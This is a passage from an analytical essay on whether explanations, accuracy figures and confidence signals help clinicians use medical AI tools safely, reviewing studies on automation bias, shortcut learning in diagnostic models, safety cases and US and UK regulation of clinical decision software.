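Several people in those interviews preferred explanations that matched how they already thought about the problem. One senior doctor liked a particular format because "it fits with my ground truth". *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports similar preferences among psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The tool in that study uses questionnaires to predict whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists liked seeing the factors for and against each prediction, because that resembled their own reasoning, and scores in a format familiar from ordinary clinical questionnaires.

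In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) tested a mock-up with 16 HIV care workers, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. It showed a patient's risk of losing control of the virus, with a LIME explanation. These participants too interpreted the predictions through clinical indicators they already knew, but stressed that patients' social circumstances were central to their own judgement of risk.

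A familiar format makes an explanation easier to read and check, but it is a poor reason to believe the output, since a tool can present a wrong conclusion in that format as easily as a right one. A developer who adjusts explanations until clinicians like them may increase their trust without reducing errors. The Danish psychologists were willing to rely on the tool for low-risk work, such as sorting patients before an interview, but only if a separate safeguard flagged any risk of suicide. To keep trusting the tool, they also wanted regular data on its performance.

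## Does telling doctors how reliable a tool is lead to better decisions?

The Danish psychologists wanted regular data on their tool's performance, and defenders of validation would say that clinicians need such data more than anything else. A confidence score, a set of possible diagnoses or a refusal to answer could also help clinicians see which outputs to doubt. But in experiments, clinicians have had trouble using both the overall figures and the signals about individual patients.

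### Knowing the overall accuracy

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them at the start that the AI was about 80% accurate, which was true because the researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures. The AI did not explain its ratings.

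The paper reports that the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, though its counts give a smaller rise, from 63.9% to 64.9%. Their accuracy rose three percentage points on pictures the AI got right and fell seven on those it got wrong. Copying the AI's answer every time would have given an accuracy of 79%.

In 1,953 of the 5,352 decisions, either the dermatologist or the AI was right at first, but not both. The AI was right in 71% of these. Yet dermatologists corrected only 10% of their mistakes when the AI was right, and changed 14% of their right answers to wrong ones when the AI was wrong. The scoring may explain part of this. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a small move could make a right answer wrong, while correcting a wrong one often meant crossing the middle. On average, the dermatologists moved the slider only about a tenth of the way towards the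 AI's rating.

The dermatologists may have made so little use of the AI because they expected to be more than 80% accurate themselves. One who thought she was right 90% of the time would sensibly have ignored a tool she was told was 80% accurate, and she got no feedback during the test that could have changed her mind. Every participant was told the 80% figure, so the study can't show whether knowing it made any difference.

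The strep throat experiment compared performance figures with explanations. According to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, clinicians' average trust was 4.65 with the figures and 4.62 when they saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's advice, both below the 4.95 for the familiar scoring rule. But the advice was always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether either kind of information helps clinicians catch a mistake.

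The wording of a label may matter as well as the number. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 lay participants, all university students, imagined that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. The paper concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. If that holds for doctors, "wrong one time in five" might be a safer label than "80% accurate".

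General training in AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower than those with error-free advice, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI, as NEJM Clinician notes. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

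### Why a true average can fail with one patient

Suppose a dermatologist and her software each judge 80 out of 100 moles correctly. If they are both wrong about the same eight moles, each also makes 12 mistakes that the other doesn't. They disagree about 24 moles, and the software is right about 12 of them. The software's 80% figure is correct and well tested, but it gives her no reason to prefer the software's opinion to her own when they disagree.

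Even the right figure for disagreements has a limit. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the tool is right. Suppose the doctor follows it in a share f of the cases where it is right and a share g of those where it is wrong. Compared with ignoring the tool, her gain in correct decisions per disagreement is

q × f − (1 − q) × g.

This comes to about three extra correct answers per 100 disagreements for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study. They would have gained about 42 by always following the AI (f = g = 1). An overall accuracy figure can lead a doctor to follow the tool more or less often, but it can't help her follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong, because the figure is the same in both cases. She needs information that varies with the patient to do that.

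The researchers in that study set the AI's ratings at random within a narrow band, so a more extreme rating was no more likely to be right. The ratings varied from picture to picture and seemed to show different levels of confidence, but the dermatologists could not have used that variation to separate good advice from bad.

Doctors also judge a tool's reliability for themselves, and a short record can mislead them. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the correct run was meant to make the system credible. Ten correct answers in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 26%, so the evidence was much weaker than it probably felt to the radiologists.

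Doctors may be slow to revise such an impression when the tool later makes mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not said whether the AI had been validated, and they suspect participants assumed it was validated and free of errors.

### Confidence scores and traffic lights

A confidence score can help only if it tends to be lower when the tool is wrong. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, describe a method that looks for signs that a case is unlike those the model learned from. The model compresses a patient's data into a short summary, and a second network tries to rebuild the data from it. With xⱼ for the original value of feature j, x̂ⱼ for the rebuilt one and ωⱼ for the feature's importance to the prediction, the uncertainty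 is

σ(x) = Σ ωⱼ × |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|.

On blood cell images, a randomly chosen wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one 93% of the time. But the score measures how familiar a case looks, so a familiar-looking cell with the wrong label can still get a low score.

Wang and colleagues then showed five medical experts nine blood cell images, each with the model's prediction and uncertainty score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance, but half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which made them look reliable. The paper doesn't report how the 12 responses divide between high and low scores, so the experts may have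 ignored the high scores or been misled by the low ones.

A sample of five experts is enough to show that overreliance happens, but not how common it is. Even if the 30 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 23% to 59%. They weren't independent, because each expert gave six responses, and two experts who agreed with everything could have produced all 12 agreements. No one saw the predictions without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced agreement.

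The researchers also showed the experts which parts of the image made the model uncertain. Their confidence tended to rise when the model's prediction was right and fall when the prediction was wrong and the uncertainty was high. The results were mixed when the prediction was wrong but the uncertainty was low. In four of those responses, the experts became more confident, and they said this was because the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty.

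This kind of explanation can still be useful because it suggests what to check. In the paper's lung cancer example, the model wrongly flagged a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that one would need to know how much he smoked, which a doctor could ask him.

The best evidence that information about reliability can help physicians comes from a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light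 for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other language models. Reviewers who didn't know the physicians' groups scored their reasoning, and the group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial didn't test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. The traffic light seems more likely to have made the difference, since only it could single out the three bad recommendations. But the traffic light may work less well in practice, because other language models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's advice but may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own.

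*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 45 studies and found only two that tested the effect of showing a tool's certainty. In one, 91 participants read electrocardiograms better with a certainty index, but their performance fell when the software reported high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking its output.

The other study had 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI was uncertain, explanations helped the experts but not the non-experts. That makes sense, since readers who see a low confidence score know to look again, and experts are better able to judge what they see.

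### Sets of possible diagnoses

A conformal prediction set is longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such sets with 450 lay participants across three tasks, including naming everyday objects in photographs. In all three, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. Conformal sets are shorter on average, and a short set also suggests that the case is easy.

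That may be part of why the lists of five diagnoses did so badly with the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. A list that always has five entries looks the same whether the model's confidence is high or low. But the result with lay participants doesn't establish that radiologists would do better with conformal sets, since they might also take the first diagnosis in the set.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out a more basic difficulty, that there is no well-defined best way for a decision-maker to use such a set. Suppose the software keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 5% and shows the dermatologist "melanoma or harmless mole". The model's estimated probability of melanoma could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, so she can't tell from the set alone whether it is above her 10% threshold for a biopsy. If the software gave her a well-calibrated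 probability, meaning that melanoma turns up in about 15% of the moles it rates at 15%, she could compare that number with her threshold. Zhu and colleagues' rule of preparing for the worst diagnosis in the set would give her a decision, but it would recommend a biopsy even if the estimated probability of melanoma were only 5%.

### Tools that decline to answer

A tool could also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that doctors who see no output will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states and, again, patients in acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for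 chronic lung disease.

Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For half of the six, at least one of the AI's three predictions was potentially harmful. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced the harmful ones with a message that the model "defers to you", and left the rest in place. The table covers only the decisions for which the prediction was potentially harmful:

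| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Among 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians would miss 11 more when the tool's prediction was withheld than when they had no tool. For pneumonia, missing needed treatment could be worse than giving some antibiotics needlessly.

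When the AI gave no output about a disease, the clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it. If so, a short notice wasn't enough to prevent the misunderstanding, because they had to tick a box before starting to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The diseases the AI did give output about may instead have come to mind more easily.

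When clinicians used AI, the share of treatments they missed rose by two percentage points among those who had used decision support software before and by 13 points among those who hadn't. Practice may help, but the experienced group also had more physicians and more older clinicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments.

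This was close to a best case for a tool that abstains. The researchers knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they hid were right. A real tool would have to decide what to hide using something like its own confidence, so it would sometimes show a wrong prediction made with high confidence and hide a right one.

### Varying reliability and explanations together

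*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing safety guarantees with explanations. Twenty-two general practitioners aged 27 to 39 diagnosed lung lesions with a conversational AI. For each case, they had up to 90 seconds to read the patient's history, test results and imaging findings. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and an explanation, and chose one of three possible diagnoses.

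The explanation came as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and the AI was either more or less reliable, because the researchers varied how often it gave wrong suggestions. Every doctor worked through five cases in each of the eight combinations. The error counts below follow from the reported percentages:

| | Wrong diagnoses | Seconds per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
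| More reliable AI | 11 of 440 | 88 | 4.66 |
| Less reliable AI | 20 of 440 | 102 | 2.72 |
| Decision tree | 6 of 220 | 93 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 10 of 220 | 106 | 3.53 |
| Table | 7 of 220 | 88 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 8 of 220 | 92 | 4.17 |

Accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, a statistically significant difference. The format of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, but it affected speed, mental effort and trust. Doctors trusted highlighted text most and found that decision trees took the least effort.

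The experiment doesn't show that explanations don't matter, because every doctor got one in every case. It shows only that four ways of presenting an explanation led to similar accuracy. The best and worst formats differed by 1.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2.0 points for reliability, but some gap between the best and worst of four formats is likely by chance alone. Doctors also made only 31 wrong diagnoses in 880 decisions, so no format could have improved accuracy much.

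Reliability here also means how often the AI was right, and Chu and colleagues don't report telling the doctors this. The doctors trusted the less reliable AI less, which suggests that they noticed its mistakes themselves. The paper doesn't give the error rates, so we can't calculate how many wrong suggestions they caught. If the less reliable AI was wrong in one case out of five, it made 88 wrong suggestions, and the doctors must have corrected at least 68 of them. That would be far better than clinicians did in most of the other experiments, perhaps because choosing among three diagnoses is easier.

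Doctors using decision trees took 79 seconds per case with the more reliable AI and 107 with the less reliable one, a much bigger increase than with the other formats. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking the AI's advice. If so, a format that is quick to read when a tool is reliable could become slow when the tool starts making mistakes, and a hospital that tested only a reliable version wouldn't discover this.

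*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations more directly, but with lay participants and no medical questions. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles with help from an AI and learned that it had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). Like the dermatologists, they relied too little on a tool that was more accurate than they were.

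In two further experiments, different groups saw different kinds of support, and the AI was right 60% of the time:

- *Visual puzzles (100 people)*: those who saw the AI's probability for each answer got 60.5% right, but none of the kinds of AI support differed significantly in accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 37.5% of the time with probabilities and 16.2% with written explanations, a difference that also fell short of significance.
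- *Logic questions from the US law school admission test (80 people)*: written explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 47.0% for probabilities and 48.5% for the bare answer. People also recovered from wrong answers more often with explanations (47.5%) than with probabilities (35.0%).

A likely reason is that a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. Doctors can check some medical claims in a similar way, such as whether a drug interacts with another on the patient's list. But they can't confirm that a mole is a melanoma by reading an argument carefully, because the diagnosis depends on what the cells look like.

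People in the puzzle experiment also didn't use all the information in the AI's probabilities. The researchers later applied a rule that accepted the AI's answer if its top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule might do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that a hospital could sometimes gain more from using the AI's confidence to decide which cases doctors review than from showing it to them.

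### Why correctness and attitude matter more consistently

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the correctness of the AI's advice and clinicians' prior attitudes to AI had the most consistent effects. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic performance in nine studies. Only one of the 11 studies that measured prior attitudes found that they made no difference to decisions. Explanations, by contrast, improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and lowered it in two.

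The formula for disagreements helps to explain this. The correctness of the advice determines q, and clinicians who sometimes follow advice will do worse when it is wrong, whether or not it comes with an explanation. Attitude raises or lowers f and g together, so it predicts how often clinicians accept advice. An explanation is supposed to widen the gap between f and g, but whether it does depends on how the clinician uses it.

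Neither consistent finding is evidence that telling doctors how reliable a tool is improves their decisions. The finding about correctness supports building and buying better tools, and the one about attitude concerns acceptance of a tool's advice, which improves decisions only if the tool is right more often than the doctor when they disagree. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice but were worse at rejecting its incorrect advice. The same review found that showing clinicians a tool's performance figures increased their trust, which could have done harm with figures like Epic's for its first sepsis model.

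## Can explanations help to make a tool safe?

Doctors have had mixed success with explanations, which they usually read one patient at a time. Developers, auditors and hospitals can also use them before a tool reaches patients, to look for faults that don't show up in its accuracy figures. If that works, explanations complement safety guarantees, because they can show whether a guarantee rests on the wrong kind of evidence.

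Many of these faults come from shortcut learning, where a model relies on something that happens to accompany the disease in its data instead of on signs of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists examples from medicine, including the make of an MRI scanner, chest drains in X-rays and surgical skin markings in photographs of moles. Suppose 90% of the melanomas in an archive have ink marks around them, but only 10% of the harmless moles do. A tool that detected only ink would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% on that archive, as good as the tool in the biopsy calculation. It would flag nothing in a clinic that photographs moles before anyone marks them.

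Setting aside part of the archive for testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because those photographs have ink on them too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) warns that test data often share the training data's false clues, so accuracy stays high while developers choose and evaluate a model. It mentions networks that appeared to detect cancer but relied on the staining patterns of particular laboratories or scanners.

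### The pneumonia model and asthma

The standard example of finding a fault by reading a model is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

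The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death, a real pattern that reflected the intensive care these patients usually got. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without those patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also got more aggressive care, and the networks would have recommended sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see its weight on asthma and change it.

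Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model consisted of 56 graphs, 46 for single features and ten for pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

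The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients got care sooner. In the AAAS talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker says he believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody knew to look for it because the rule-based model happened to have no rule about it.

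External testing would probably have missed this, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients with pneumonia aggressively and the predictions would have been accurate there too. As Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a model scores better on the test set if it learns these patterns, and correcting them would tend to make it look worse. A randomised trial might have exposed the fault, but only by sending some patients with asthma home, so reading the model was a much safer way to find it.

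But this is a success for interpretable models, not for post hoc explanations. The researchers inferred what the neural network must have learned from a different model trained on the same data, without explaining the network itself. The rule also looked dangerous only to people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. For chest pain and lung disease, Caruana and colleagues can only suspect the same cause and recommend an investigation. Repairing the model takes outside knowledge too. An expert can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, but can't determine how high the risk would be without intensive treatment from data on patients who nearly all received it.

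Somebody could have found the asthma fault without reading any model, by changing "no" to "yes" for asthma in a few hundred records and seeing the network's predicted risk fall. But they would have had to suspect asthma first. The advantage of 56 readable graphs is that a doctor can go through them all without already suspecting a particular fault.

### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources perfectly predicted the diagnosis. The Allen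 School (2021), the researchers' computer science school, quotes Janizek as saying that such data let a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Those networks also did well on new images from the same source and badly on images from other sources, and simpler models were no better.

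External testing had already shown that the networks were unreliable, and the explanations helped to show why. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image, or the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays of patients without COVID-19 until they resembled those of patients with it. This network changed the lungs much as the disease would, but it also added or removed letters and altered the image borders.

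Heat maps can mislead, so the team checked them by experiment. They swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose about a millionfold for the second. When the team swapped random patches of the same size, at most four swaps in 1,000 had as large an effect. This is much better evidence than the heat maps alone, because it shows directly that the letters changed the output.

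DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing isn't enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in the clinic. Their argument for the first claim is good, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in both datasets, so part of the performance that the networks kept on the Spanish data may have been spurious too. The second claim goes further than the evidence. The external test was enough to reject these networks, and the team had suspected a problem from the start because of where the images came from. Explanations would be essential only for a network that used a shortcut and still passed every external test, and these networks failed the external test.

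At least one model from that period, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts*. It is unclear whether anyone used it on patients, and DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they have a model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. The networks could separate positive from negative cases by image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. This method finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has built a detector for.

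### Looking inside a network

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a newer kind of audit, for a network meant to detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, and every patient with a pneumothorax in the network's training data already had one. The network could therefore learn to detect drains instead. It would then score very well on a test with similar images but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

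The audit uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an image network's internal numbers into separate features. For each feature, an AI model processes the five training X-rays where that feature is most active, with the active areas highlighted, and scores the feature from 0, for real evidence of pneumothorax, to 10, for a false clue such as a device or a border.

This is a sensible answer to the interpretability gap. If the highlighted areas in all five images have little in common except tubes, the network is probably reacting to the tubes rather than the lung behind them. But the AI model that does the scoring can also be wrong, and a hospital with enough X-rays of untreated patients could run a simpler test by trying the network on those.

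Audits like this are better at finding faults than at ruling them out, so a developer who finds nothing suspicious has only weak evidence that the tool is safe. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* points out that networks can use cues that people don't notice, and no human reviewer would recognise such a cue in a heat map. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that heat-map audits can hide shortcuts that vary in position or appear in only some images. According to *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025), researchers also lack good methods for proving an explanation wrong.

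### Explanations in a safety case

Engineers in other safety-critical fields combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this tool is safe for sorting urgent skin referrals", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by a piece of evidence. A reviewer can then see which claims lack support.

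Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, drafted part of a safety case for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean putting it back in an emergency, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of pneumonia. The researchers chose a neural network with an AUC of 0.923 over logistic regression with 0.827, and used explanations to support three claims:

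| Claim | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|
| Training reflected the safety requirement | For one wrong prediction, 3 of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. The team left such patients out. |
| The model relies on medically valid factors | Sedation, oxygen supply, ventilator mode and two airway pressures mattered most. Age, gender and ethnicity hardly mattered. |
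| The model is robust | For one patient, the software found changes that would reverse the prediction, and each involved at least five of the 25 features. |

This evidence is thin, as Jia and colleagues partly acknowledge when they accept that one patient can't establish robustness. Even for that patient, finding a reversal that takes five changes doesn't show that four would never be enough. Showing that would require a proof of the kind that formal verification provides.

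The list of valid factors may also be less reassuring than it looks. Doctors choose the ventilator mode, and when they are already preparing to remove the tube, they may switch to one that lets the patient breathe more independently. The network could then be predicting the doctors' decision, much as Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders. Clinicians would still find the list sensible, because it would reflect what they do.

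Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves, and that clinical trials will often be needed too. They built their model on past records and had not used it on a ward.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes making such evidence routine in England. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, already require a log of hazards, a safety case and monitoring after launch. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, argues that the standards suit software with fixed rules and don't define what evidence of an AI model's reasoning should look like. He would add explanations at five points:

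- *Identifying hazards*: rankings of the most influential features, to reveal bias or dependence on the wrong data.
- *Validation*: explanations of individual outputs, to compare with clinical reasoning.
- *Clinical evaluation*: tests of whether clinicians understand the explanations.
- *Controlling risks*: a summary in the safety case that links the findings to the remaining risks.
- *Monitoring*: regular checks on whether the explanations change after launch.

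So far this is only a proposal, which Gigiu illustrates with a simulated sepsis tool. In his example, SHAP shows that the tool gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers log this as a hazard and retrain the tool, and the weights then look more balanced. A hospital would still need to know whether the retrained tool missed fewer patients, because a model can have sensible-looking weights and still be less accurate.

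Monitoring may be the most useful of the five. A hospital might not learn for years that its software had cleared a melanoma, but it could notice within days that the heat maps had started highlighting the edges of the photographs instead of the moles, perhaps because of a new camera. That would be a good reason to check the software's accuracy, though it wouldn't prove that accuracy had fallen. Simpler signals, such as a sudden rise in alerts, can give a similar warning without explanations, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

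### The British regulator's project

Brunel University London, NHS England and the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), have explored these questions with regulators and clinicians. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*. In four workshops, an expert group examined three models that predicted heart attacks from 10,000 synthetic patient records.

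The regulators mainly wanted to know which features each model relied on overall, and these differed between models. One of logistic regression's top five features, for instance, was living in the North East of England, while the random forest relied more on weight and blood pressure. The regulators concluded that developers should compare several models, and check their features against medical knowledge, before choosing one. They had little interest in why a model gave a particular output, beyond whether clinicians could use such explanations safely.

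In one of the outputs they saw, the neural network was 97% confident that a low-risk patient was at high risk. LIME attributed this to factors including age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a previous stroke. These are all good medical reasons to worry about a heart attack, so nothing in the explanation would have alerted a doctor to the mistake.

The project then ran a pilot with eight other clinicians and ten synthetic patients. The clinicians judged each patient's risk, then saw the neural network's answer, its confidence and a LIME explanation, and could change their minds. Most were initially right about all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk ones. The network was right about four in each group.

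The clinicians and the network disagreed about six patients, and in five cases the clinicians switched to the network's answer. Their accuracy improved overall, but the counts imply that the network was right in only four of the six disagreements, so at least one of the five changes was for the worse. In one case, the clinicians gave up a correct judgement that a patient was at high risk. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Alattal and colleagues warn that overreliance is a safety concern and recommend training clinicians in when to disregard such tools.

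The pilot was tiny, and the clinicians saw the answer, the confidence and the explanation together, so it can't show which of the three changed their minds. The choice of model is also odd, because the neural network had an AUC of 0.80, while logistic regression, which needs no post hoc explanation, had 0.90. Regulators prefer simpler models when they perform as well, and by that standard the pilot should have used logistic regression.

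### Auditing a model and justifying one output

Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for examining a model in general but not for judging an individual output. The work on shortcuts supports this distinction. DeGrave and colleagues had many X-rays with known diagnoses and altered the images to test their suspicions, whereas a doctor has one patient, doesn't know the diagnosis and has no time for experiments. *Explainability in action* likewise offers its advice on explanation methods for health records as help with debugging models, not as guidance for clinical use.

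An audit is still difficult. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests comparing the main features behind a model's right outputs with those behind its wrong ones, but notes that the two sets may overlap. An auditor may therefore need hundreds of cases to find a difference that a doctor could not see in a single case.

Cinà and colleagues reply that checking individual outputs can also reveal faults in the tool as a whole. If a nurse saw "antibiotic ordered" at the top of three sepsis alerts in a row, she might realise that the tool was reacting to what doctors already suspected, and report it. They add that explanations can save time and money by exposing an implausible model before anyone trials it.

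They are right about this, but their point doesn't address Ghassemi and colleagues' objection. The nurse's discovery would help future patients by getting the tool fixed. It wouldn't show her whether the patient in front of her had sepsis.

To benefit from such discoveries, a hospital also has to collect them. Suppose that 5% of a skin tool's flags depend on ink, and each dermatologist sees 20 flags a month. A dermatologist would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one such flag in a given month, but she might easily dismiss it as a fluke. If 20 dermatologists reported what they saw, the hospital would have about 20 cases a month and would almost certainly notice the pattern. Doctors who consult heat maps only when they disagree with the software would report fewer. The hospital could address this by having someone review a random sample of outputs each month, including those nobody had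 questioned.

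## What do regulators and liability law require?

A hospital that reviews a sample of outputs every month may be doing more than the law requires, depending on the country and the tool's legal classification. Unusually, US law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check the reasons for its output themselves.

### An explanation in place of FDA review

The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets it. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

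- *Inputs*: it doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- *Medical information*: it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or general material such as clinical guidelines.
- *Recommendations*: it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
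- *Independent review*: it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The dermatologist's software doesn't meet the exemption's requirement for inputs because it analyses a photograph. The FDA's examples of devices include software that maps a skin lesion and its surroundings to decide whether the lesion is malignant. The dermatologist's software still wouldn't be exempt if it explained its verdict perfectly or gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead.

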